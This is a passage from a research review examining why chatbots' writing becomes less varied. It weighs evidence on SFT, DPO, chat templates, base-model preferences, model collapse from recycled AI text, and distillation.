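The lighthouse keepers are harder to explain as imitation of the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's post-training data for the 11 words that recurred in 88.3% of their sample of stories, some of which were by an Olmo model. Only 2,092 (3.0%) of the 68,674 stories in the SFT data contained any of these words. The share was 8.0% among the preferred answers in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. A model that used these words only as often as its training data did would write far fewer stories containing them.

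Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training might teach models to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in that data, which would leave the harmless lighthouse stories. That could be part of the answer, but to raise a 3% share to 88% only by removing other stories, training would have to suppress more than 99% of them.

The 3% may be the wrong starting point, though. The test gave the models bare requests such as "Write a story", but about three-quarters of the training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and many of those people wanted fan fiction about particular characters. The relevant figure for imitation is how often the training examples answer a bare request with a story that includes a lighthouse, which Hamilton and Mimno don't report. If they do so most of the time, imitation would be enough to explain the models' lighthouses.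 If the rate is closer to 3%, something later in training must have amplified a small tendency.

### The case against DPO

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety to DPO instead and concludes that SFT leaves variety mostly intact. Liu put 200 questions about common misconceptions to each model ten times, grouped the answers by the pairs of characters they shared, and measured the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group. For the Zephyr models, which are based on Mistral 7B, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. For Tülu 3, it was 0% for the base model and after SFT, and 0.5% after DPO.

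These numbers amount to only zero, three and eight questions for Zephyr, and one question for Tülu 3. The largest gap in the paper, between 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the chatbot, isn't broken down by stage.

Liu's measure also counts only whether a model's answers all fall into a single group. Suppose a base model gives ten different answers to a question, the SFT model gives two and the DPO model gives one. The measure would show no change until DPO, although SFT had removed eight of the ten answers. An average of similarities, such as the one used for Olmo 3, would show most of the change at SFT. The results also depend on how answers are grouped. On the full set of 790 questions, one chatbot gave a single group of answers 40% of the time when Liu compared characters and 79% of the time when Liu compared embeddings.

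Still, Liu has evidence about Zephyr that is better than the counts. The model's average uncertainty about the next token fell from 1.175 to 1.055 during SFT and then to 0.776 during DPO, so about 70% of the fall came from DPO. DPO probably did more of the narrowing in that family, at least token by token.

Uncertainty about the next token differs from variety among whole answers, as the stories that all ended in a wedding party showed. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues separated the two and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite that paper as attributing the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward step. They cite another study as finding that the loss was steepest at DPO when models wrote narratives.

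*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), models got better at solving a reasoning problem on the first attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning didn't restore what they had lost.

The Olmo 3 figures suggest that these studies needn't contradict one another. On news summaries, SFT reduced Instruct's diversity by a fifth, and DPO then removed more than half of the original amount. On stories, SFT accounts for most of Instruct's fall. Researchers testing Instruct could therefore attribute the loss mainly to DPO or to SFT, depending on which task they chose. DPO's effect also depends on the earlier stages. It could remove little from Think's summaries because SFT had already cut their diversity from 0.279 to 0.083.

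Conjecture's researchers pointed out that ordinary SFT usually has no KL penalty. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, SFT could in theory make a model's prose more generic. The penalty in RLHF only keeps the model near its SFT starting point, so this argument doesn't rule out the later stages as a cause.

### What the chat template does

Part of the narrowing depends on the prompt's format. Software wraps each message to a chatbot in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. SFT examples normally have the same markers. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same requests with and without the template. Responses were more diverse without it in 41 of 45 comparisons.

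On one story-completion task, removing the template doubled Llama 3 8B's semantic diversity, from 0.19 to 0.38. Diversity also rose from 0.39 to 0.56 in a version of Tülu 3 8B trained with SFT but not DPO, so the effect doesn't require preference data. When asked for random news, one model wrote overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with just the plain words "user" and "assistant", preserved much of the effect. Telling a model to be creative while keeping the template barely increased the diversity of its stories.

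SFT probably teaches a model to write like an assistant when it sees the markers of an assistant's turn. Without the markers, some of the base model's variety comes back, though part of that variety may be the model straying from the task. A small Llama model that Yun and colleagues trained with the template met the demands of an instruction-following test 31% of the time with the markers and 16% without them.

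They also trained a copy of that model on the same examples without the markers. It followed instructions as well as the first copy, so a chatbot doesn't need the markers to be useful. Its answers to factual questions were much more varied (0.72 against 0.50), but on two of the three story tasks the gain was slight, from 0.36 to 0.40 and from 0.38 to 0.39. For those stories, most of the narrowness seems to come from the examples, not the markers.

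Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by making the Think models skip their reasoning. They report that this restored no diversity on any task and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. Their figures for news summaries don't support this, since diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220, though the summaries also became much worse. The story results fit the conclusion better, since diversity rose only from 0.199 to 0.245. The experiment left the chat format unchanged, so it doesn't conflict with the template results, and training can store a narrow way of answering in the weights and still make it depend on certain markers.

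### Repairing the examples

If a model picks up the narrowness of its SFT examples, more varied examples should make it more varied. Springer and colleagues tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by training copies of a model on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, the copies trained on a wider range of topics also wrote about a wider range. In other experiments, models wrote less varied stories when they fitted their examples more closely or were trained on more of them. This may be why larger chatbots in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, although the larger base models were more varied.

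Springer and colleagues also developed a fix. Before SFT, they train the model on ordinary text that another model has tagged for topic, place, characters and other features, so it learns to write tags as well as prose. The SFT examples also carry tags, but the model is not trained to predict them. It therefore learns to write a story that fits given tags without learning which tags are common in the examples. When somebody asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags and then follows them. Asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", a model with ordinary SFT wrote about a girl named Alice in a tiny cottage, while the model trained with tags set its story in Baghdad.

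The largest base model scored 8.56 on a scale of variety in plot, place, names and other features. The same model scored 6.88 after ordinary SFT, while the repaired model scored 8.30, recovering about 85% of the lost variety. When the researchers stopped the repaired model from writing tags first, its score fell to 7.01.

Both models learned from the same example answers, so the experiment separates what a story is about from how the model tells it. Ordinary SFT trains the model to copy both the content and the style of the examples. The repair blocks only the copying of content, and by design the model still learns its style from the examples. The repair should therefore help a lot when a chatbot always picks the same plot, but much less when it ends every story with the same kind of sentence.

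Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, left the method alone and supplied more human answers. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt coincide, C, and proved that

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

The KL divergence here measures how far the model is from the distribution of human answers, and SFT on those answers reduces it. If it falls to 0.01, the rate at which two of the model's answers match can differ from the human rate by at most 10 percentage points. For example, if two people's answers match 10% of the time, two of the model's answers can match at most 20% of the time.

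The experiments fit the theory. Before this training, three of four small chatbots gave matching answers to survey questions about 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, and with enough examples all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and became less varied. SFT therefore moves a model towards its examples rather than inherently narrowing it, which helps variety if the examples come from thousands of survey respondents but hurts it if they come from two teachers.

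Prose is a much harder case because the divergence for a whole story adds up over its tokens. An error of 0.005 per token reaches 1 after 200 tokens, at which point the bound allows any difference. Skobelev and colleagues didn't test stories, and a company would need many human answers to similar requests to test them.

Both repairs also stop at SFT, while commercial chatbots are then trained on preferences. Olmo 3 gives some idea of what that later training might do. After SFT, Instruct's broader examples left its stories somewhat more varied than Think's (0.276 against 0.240), but by the end of training the gap had nearly closed (0.202 against 0.199). Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data can delay the loss of variety but may not raise its final level, and that raising it probably requires changing the training objective too.

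## Whether base models already converge

Chatbots may favour certain plots and images because the base model already learned strong preferences for them from human writing, rather than because of their SFT examples. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that post-training reveals and amplifies these existing preferences but doesn't introduce new ones. If so, more varied SFT examples might not make chatbots' writing much more varied.

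### Similar answers after the first stage

Fortier and colleagues gave the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to four open models after each stage of post-training. They then calculated the average cosine similarity among 50 answers to each request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
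| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The Olmo models were nearly as repetitive after SFT as at the end of training, but the Tülu models weren't. Tülu 3 8B's score of 0.706 after SFT is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs of chatbot answers that express different ideas. DPO may therefore have caused much of the narrowing in that model.

The requests that drew the most similar answers after one stage generally did so after the next. The rank correlations, which would be 1 if the order never changed, were between 0.870 and 0.994. Fortier and colleagues infer that later stages raise overall similarity without changing which requests it affects. But the order could stay much the same even if every stage changed which answers the model tends to give, because some requests leave less room for variety than others. One of the 100 asks for a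 sentence ending in "apple", and most such sentences will be about eating or picking one, whoever writes them.

These figures also can't show whether SFT created the similarity or revealed similarity already present in the base models, because they leave out the base models, which seldom respond coherently to a bare request. The researchers changed the SFT examples to find out.

### The river and the sandwich

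The researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small public dataset that contains no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and the researchers avoided images that might influence the results.

The tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. Its most common images were a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language, while its metaphors for hope were more varied. Across the five topics, the most common image appeared in an average of 39% of the answers. The SFT examples didn't contain these pairings, so the model had probably learned them earlier. However, Claude wrote the added metaphors, and their polished style may have steered the model towards a kind of writing in which rivers are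 common.

Next, the researchers added one metaphor on each test topic. When it used the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image made up only 1–12%. Implausible images appeared in none of the answers, even though training went through the examples 14 times. The example for time began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", and the one for doubt compared it to a piece of sushi. The researchers had trained only a small set of added weights, but they got the same result for the food images when they repeated the experiment with all the weights.

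The model began to use the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies of it. A company's SFT data, which has millions of examples, could easily repeat a metaphor more often than that. Fortier and colleagues consider even one copy a strong test, because chatbots converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data.

The contrast between amplifying an image and introducing one may also be smaller than it looks. In the repeat with all the weights, one added example raised the river from 57% to 90% of time metaphors, which multiplies its odds by about seven. Suppose the sandwich started at one in 10,000 and one example had the same effect. Its share would rise to 0.07%, and a sample of 100 metaphors would almost certainly contain no sandwiches. If each further copy also multiplied the odds by seven, five copies would raise the share to

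odds = 0.0001 × 7⁵ ≈ 1.7, or about 63% of answers

This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the sandwich's starting probability, and the river's gain was larger than those for the other topics. But it shows that one process could explain both results. SFT may raise the odds of whatever is in its examples, with the gain visible only for images that were already fairly common.

The implausible examples did make the favourite image less common for all five topics, by 4 to 47 percentage points, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that more varied SFT data might not help. After a single example about a cupcake, the photograph fell from 79% to 32% of nostalgia metaphors, although no cupcakes appeared. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs, but odd examples might make a model more varied even if it never copies them.

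### Prompting a base model like a chatbot

Fortier and colleagues then tested three base models without fine-tuning. The plainest prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the model had to complete. A second version began with "Sure! Happy to help." so that it looked like the start of a chatbot's answer. The table shows the most common image in completions of this second version.

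| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

The plain prompt produced much more varied metaphors. Llama compared nostalgia to the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen, and images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. The count of images exaggerates the difference somewhat, because these completions often didn't follow the "X is a Y" pattern and the researchers' software couldn't always identify the image. But embedding similarity was also lower with the plain prompt.

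Time is an extreme case here, as it was when Schaeffer and colleagues compared it with other topics. For the other four topics, the most common image averaged only 34% of the answers. That is a clear preference, but far weaker than the near-unanimity of finished chatbots on some questions.

A third kind of prompt listed three metaphors for the model to continue. When the examples were very familiar, such as love as a drug, 82% of the model's metaphors for time were rivers and 17% were thieves. With less conventional examples, which used a library, a garden and a kettle, the river's share fell to 27% and the model produced 26 images other than rivers and thieves. Mist, seeds and fog became more common when the examples came from nature. This suggests that a base model has many sets of favourites and that which set it uses depends on the prompt, with clichéd examples making another cliché more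 likely.

The opening "Sure! Happy to help." is also a hint, and may have pointed to chatbots by the time these models were trained. Their training text probably included some chatbot answers, so a base model that continues such an opening with a river could be imitating a chatbot. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more chatbot text. If the base models were imitating chatbots, they would have learned this sameness from the results of earlier chatbots' post-training.

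### From thief to river

Parikh found independent support for the argument in a much wider set of questions. For each of 96 one-word categories, Parikh took the chatbots' most common answers, about six per category, and checked which one each of several open base models rated most likely. The base models rated the chatbots' top answer most likely in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. The Olmo 3.1 32B base model already did so in 68% of categories. SFT left that figure unchanged but raised the top answer's average share of the probability among these answers from 44% to 58%.

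Training doesn't always preserve the order, though. When Parikh asked the Olmo 3.1 32B base model to pick a word, none of its 199 answers was "serendipity". After SFT, it was the top answer, with 27 of 198. Later stages made it rarer again, and two smaller model families didn't produce it at any stage. Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word, including some in which a simulated tool returns a random word. The tool returns "serendipity" most often, so the model could have learned the answer from those examples, but Parikh found only a correlation.

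In Fortier and colleagues' study, the most common metaphors also changed with training. Given the chatbot-like opening, Llama's base model most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, language to a bridge and hope to a light. After the SFT with 30 added metaphors, it most often compared them to a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the river and the shadow were still the most common metaphors for their subjects.

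As a base model, Olmo 3 7B compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers. The paper also prints one time metaphor from each of four post-trained models at each of three stages, and all twelve use a river, including the three from Olmo 3 7B. One answer per stage is a small sample, and the prompts were worded differently. Even so, post-training seems to have replaced Olmo's strong preference for the thief with one for the river, the image that other companies' chatbots use. Pretraining may explain why a model has a few favourite images, but not why rival chatbots settle on the same one.

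It also isn't clear what makes an image a favourite, or whether the model simply repeats whatever was most frequent in its training text. Fortier and colleagues say a preliminary analysis found that frequency alone couldn't predict convergence, but they give no figures and didn't study the training text directly. Parikh also found that chatbots don't simply pick the most common word. Among the answers given, the most common English word was the top answer in only 14 of the 96 categories. But overall frequency may be the wrong measure. "River" could be a fairly ordinary word and still be the most frequent continuation of "time is a", and neither study reports how often words follow a given phrase.

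Some evidence suggests that house style also goes back to pretraining. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for grammatical patterns that recur across a model's answers, such as a verb followed by "a", two adjectives joined by "and", and a noun ("creates a unique and intense experience"). They used OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3 with public training data. About 75% of the patterns that its post-trained version overused were among the most common in a sample of its pretraining text, compared with 35% of the patterns in human writing. The model had learned these patterns by its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens. This traces the patterns to pretraining, but it doesn't show that the base model used them as heavily as the chatbot did.

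### Why base models still look more varied

Many other comparisons find base models more varied, including the one of Olmo 3 stories, where SFT halved the variety. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reached a similar result a year before the metaphor experiments, which West also worked on. The paper compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions on tasks that reward unpredictability.

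In one task, the models played rock paper scissors against a program that could see the probability of each move. Random play would break even on average. The largest base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, while Meta's own post-trained version lost 50 more. In another task, people judged four-line poems on everyday subjects. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant one. Its winning poem on coffee was about adenosine, neurotransmitters and synapses. One post-trained model opened three of its five coffee poems with "Rich aroma fills the air". Readers' overall preferences correlated much more strongly with pleasantness than with originality.

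The random-number task shows how both findings can be true. When asked for a whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models chose 7 far more often than any other number, and Meta's version chose it most of the time. The base model's answers were much more even, but 7 was also its most common choice. A study of the most common answer will therefore find the bias already in the base model, while a study of how varied the answers are will find that most of the narrowing happens during post-training. Reward maximization could turn a slight lead for 7 into a large one.

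The prompt matters too. A base model predicts text by many kinds of writer, so its probability for a river is an average:

P(river) = Σ_k P(writer of type k) · P(river | writer of type k)

Suppose that helpful explainers write 10% of the text that follows a plain prompt and use a river metaphor 87% of the time, while everyone else uses one 5% of the time. Rivers then make up about 13% of the metaphors. If adding "Sure! Happy to help." makes the model predict only what a helpful explainer would write, the share rises to 87%, although the model itself hasn't changed. SFT could have the same effect permanently by making that kind of writer the default. In *The Price of Format*, removing the chat markers restored some of the lost variety, which fits this account.

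Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested a similar idea by measuring how many next tokens a model has to choose from. Their branching factor is

B = exp(average entropy per token)

where entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. If a model always chose evenly among four tokens, B would be 4. Post-training reduced B by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The researchers then had a base model, Llama 3 70B, write answers, but whenever it was unsure of the next word, a small post-trained model supplied one. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor fell in much the same way as after post-training. Yang and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that it already had. The experiment favours that conclusion somewhat, because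 the post-trained model stepped in at exactly the points where the base model had the most options.

If this account is right, a base model should write quite differently when it continues a particular person's text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports this pattern, summarizing tests in which models continued human texts from many genres and base models generally matched the style of each genre better than post-trained ones did. The account also implies that comparisons of base models and chatbots depend heavily on the prompt. West and Potts worded some instructions differently for the base model, which often needs more context, and their base model might have written less original poems after a chatbot-like opening.

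### Base models from before ChatGPT

Older base models could show whether the convergence comes from human writing or from chatbot text. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) used davinci, the GPT-3 base model whose random numbers Janus had found fairly evenly spread. They hired 38 people to write 300 short argumentative essays. The writers wrote a third of them alone, a third with suggestions from davinci, and a third with suggestions from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays it helped with.

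The researchers reduced every essay to its main points and measured how far the points in essays on the same topic overlapped. The average overlap was 0.1536 for people writing alone, 0.1578 for those using davinci and 0.1660 for those using the RLHF model. Only the RLHF model made the essays significantly more alike. The increase with davinci was about a third as large and could be due to chance.

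This counts against the idea that a base model makes all writing converge, but it doesn't test Fortier and colleagues' claim. Davinci was continuing essays that different people had begun, and a base model should follow each writer's lead. Nobody seems to have prompted it with a list of familiar metaphors or an opening like "Sure! Happy to help." and counted how often river metaphors appear in its output.

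Newer models trained only on old text would allow a cleaner test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, including Talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM, whose training text stops in 1913. One version of TypewriterLM has been through SFT on LIMA, the dataset that Fortier and colleagues used. Researchers could give the base version three familiar metaphors from its own period and ask it to complete a fourth about time. If it compared time to a river as often as Llama did, chatbot text couldn't be the cause. If its answers stayed varied, it would seem more likely that recent base models picked up their favourites from chatbots, although TypewriterLM's smaller and older training set could also explain the variety.

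## Recycled model text in training data

Recent base models may have learned some of the imagery they use most often from text that earlier chatbots wrote. Such text can enter training data when companies collect web pages written by chatbots, when developers deliberately train models on another model's answers, and when people publish or submit writing that a chatbot has polished. If rival companies all train on the same chatbots' prose, their next models should sound more alike, whatever gave the first chatbots their style.

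### How rare phrases disappear

Model collapse is the loss of rare content when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, divide it into two stages. Early on, a model loses rare content. Later, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

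Chance alone can start the process. Suppose people use a certain phrase in one text out of 1,000, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If the model then writes 1,000 texts, the chance that none of them contains the phrase is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If a rare phrase is missing from the first model's texts, a second model that learns only from those texts and copies their frequencies exactly will never use it, and neither will any later model. A phrase that survives the first round can still disappear in the next. After ten rounds, there is about an 84% chance that the phrase has disappeared. If it survives, it appears in about six texts on average, so a few rare phrases become more common while most disappear.

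Training on more text makes losing the phrase much less likely. A sample of 10,000 texts has less than a one in 20,000 chance of missing it, and companies train on far more text than that. Real models also give some probability to phrases that were not in their training data. And because chance losses are random, two companies that each recycled their own output would lose different phrases, making their chatbots less alike. For model collapse to make rival chatbots alike, the companies must share recycled text, or something must favour the same phrases at each of them.

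Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then gave it each 64-token passage and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced a new dataset of the same size, on which they trained the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later models learned only from generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly when the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training data and trained for ten passes instead of five.

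The way Shumailov and colleagues generated text probably made the loss worse. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This discards rare phrasing in every generation, even if the model has learned its data perfectly.

Text from the late stage of model collapse doesn't look much like generic prose. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Chatbots' prose is fluent, so only the early stage, when models lose rare content, plausibly explains its sameness.

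### Replacing old data or adding to it

A company can keep its old data when it collects new pages. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which the researchers either substituted for the old data or added to it. The models' error on stories like the originals rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

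Accumulation also gives later models more text to learn from, but this explains only part of its benefit. When the researchers replaced the old stories with the same amount of new model text, the error still rose, though more slowly.

Their mathematical analysis uses a simple linear model. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, E, so n generations produce a total of n · E. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller part of the training data, and the total stays below

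E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = E · π²/6 ≈ 1.64 · E

however many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays within a limit, but a limit on error doesn't guarantee variety. When they repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories. A comparable fiction model might still write every main kind of story but lose the odd names and unexpected endings. TinyStories also can't show what happens to human prose, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories.

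Later work has mostly supported the reply. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) summarizes research showing that accumulating old data controls the error and regularly adding new real data prevents collapse. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) point out in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* that developers of the Llama, GPT and Phi models reused old data and added to it, so completely replacing old data is an unrealistic scenario. Theorists are still working out how much real data is necessary. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a result for repeatedly fitted bell curves, titled "Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes".

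Vu and colleagues also studied models that train on one another's output. They found that a model can benefit by learning things its own data lacked, but that the models' performance on shared tasks can become more alike. This makes convergence between different companies' models plausible, though models can perform similarly without writing similarly.

### When the recycled text is already narrow

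Most of this theory concerns errors that build up over many generations. With chatbots, one generation might be enough, because their text is already less varied than people's. Oak came first on 31% of the American students' lists of trees, but it made up 95% of chatbots' answers. If chatbots wrote a quarter of the texts in which somebody names a tree, a base model that matched those texts would say oak

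0.75 × 31% + 0.25 × 95% = 47%

of the time. Every company that collected the same texts would get the same push towards oak. Reward maximization would then start from a stronger preference, and a smaller reward lead would be enough to make the answer nearly unanimous. Accumulation wouldn't prevent this, because the human texts are still in the mixture.

### How much of the web chatbots have written

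In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. They estimate that 24% of pages with enough text to test contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

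The Pew Research Center's estimate is much lower. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues added a second detector and corrected for errors. In their tests, Open Pangram missed just over a quarter of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting Pew's figure for misses at that rate alone would raise it only to about 14%, which leaves much of the gap between the two estimates unexplained.

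Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports estimates by the search-marketing firm Graphite that the share of new English-language articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025. Graphite suggests that growth stalled because such articles do poorly in search results.

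The share of AI text in training data can differ from its share on the web, because companies choose which pages to use. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-connected sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, which include the Internet Archive and Harvard. A company that favoured well-linked sites would collect less AI text.

As chatbots write more web pages, their stylistic habits are becoming more common online. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, while constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. A base model trained on recent pages will therefore learn these habits as ordinary features of web prose.

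### What developers disclose

Outsiders know much less about the training data of commercial models. Vu and colleagues note that developers' papers since 2023 don't give specifics, perhaps because of copyright lawsuits. But training data contained machine-written text even before ChatGPT. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reported significant amounts of it, such as machine translations, in C4, a collection of web text used to train several models.

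Some developers add model text to their training data on purpose. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom that was pretrained on 8.2 trillion tokens, including synthetic text from other companies' open models. Microsoft has included model-written "textbooks" in the training data for its Phi models since the first version.

Phi-4 is evidence against the idea that training on model text automatically makes a model conventional. Its training data included synthetic textbooks, yet it gave the least conventional answers of 105 models in Parikh's one-word test. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the kind of recycled text matters as well as the amount. Synthetic textbooks may affect a model differently from ordinary chatbot answers.

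### Six generations of stories

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how recycling affects style. They fine-tuned the small model OPT-350M on human writing, had it write a new dataset, and trained a fresh copy of OPT-350M on that. They continued for six generations with stories, news summaries and scientific abstracts. The table gives the results for stories, where higher numbers mean more variety.

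| Writer | Distinct three-word phrases | Variety of sentence structure | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| First model | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Second model | 43.1 | 3.41 | 42.5 |
| Sixth model | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

The first model was trained on stories written by people, so recycling can't explain why its own stories were less varied than theirs. The drop between the human stories and the first model's accounts for more than four-fifths of the total fall in distinct phrases. Part of the fall may come from the sampling settings, which favoured likely words. Recycling had a much larger effect on sentence structure, which lost over half its variety between the first model and the sixth.

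The variety of meaning among the stories hardly changed, perhaps because different prompts kept their subjects distinct. Post-training, by contrast, made Olmo 3's stories more alike in meaning. Recycling is therefore a better candidate explanation for chatbots' shared style than for their repeated choice of the same plot.

The scientific abstracts show how recycling can create a mannerism. Human researchers often include a link to their code or data. After a few generations, the models repeatedly added links, and one abstract by the fifth-generation model contained five links.

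Guo and colleagues also tried adding new human stories, about a fifth of the training data in each generation, but this barely slowed the decline. Discarding the 20% of generated stories that scored lowest on a test of acceptable English made the decline worse, probably because such filters favour common phrasing.

In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, keeping 10% of the original data prevented most of the damage. The two experiments measured different things. A model can still predict human text fairly well after its own writing has become less varied, so a remedy for collapse may do little to preserve variety in style.

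### Inheriting a teacher's voice

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, and the trained model may pick up the other's style directly. Lambert describes distillation as common, including within companies, where a large internal model may supply answers for training others. Developers outside OpenAI have also imitated its models since the early days of ChatGPT. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) lists datasets such as Alpaca and ShareGPT, whose usual purpose was to make smaller public models imitate closed ones.

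Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that student models reproduce the recurring grammatical patterns of their teacher models. Shared phrases alone did not reliably identify a student's teacher.

These patterns can last through later training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 public models descended from versions of Alibaba's Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Ten of the 12 had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new R1 answers. The researchers compared each model's grammatical patterns with those of several possible teachers, looking for an unusually close match. On all four sets of prompts, their method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models, and it correctly did not identify R1 as the teacher of the two Qwen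 models from before the distillation.

Readers may not notice such an inheritance, however. Jang and colleagues also asked two language models to identify the teacher from the text. They were right for 11 or 12 of the 12 models with mathematics prompts, but for at most one with conversational prompts.

Distillation can make rival companies' chatbots alike only if the companies use the same teacher or similar ones. Some open developers share teachers. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2, for example, was trained on GPT-4o's answers, as was Tülu 3. The evidence is weaker for the largest companies. Jang and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit using their models' output to train competitors and have reported attempts to collect it for that purpose. These reports suggest that some developers want to copy the leading chatbots, but don't show that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were trained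 on one another's output.

Training on text from the same model also explains the similarities between chatbots rather poorly. It should make them alike in manner as well as ideas, but Qiu and colleagues found that different models were most alike in meaning and least alike in how their answers open and close. Each company could have retrained the openings and closings afterwards, since they are probably among the easiest features to change.

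### Human writing with a chatbot's polish

Even if a company removed every chatbot-written page from its data, it would still collect prose that people had edited with chatbots. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such editing in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. The research covered more than 880,000 texts, but the 21–50% fall it reported in the variance of writing complexity comes from an experiment on a much smaller set. Summaries often combine the two figures.

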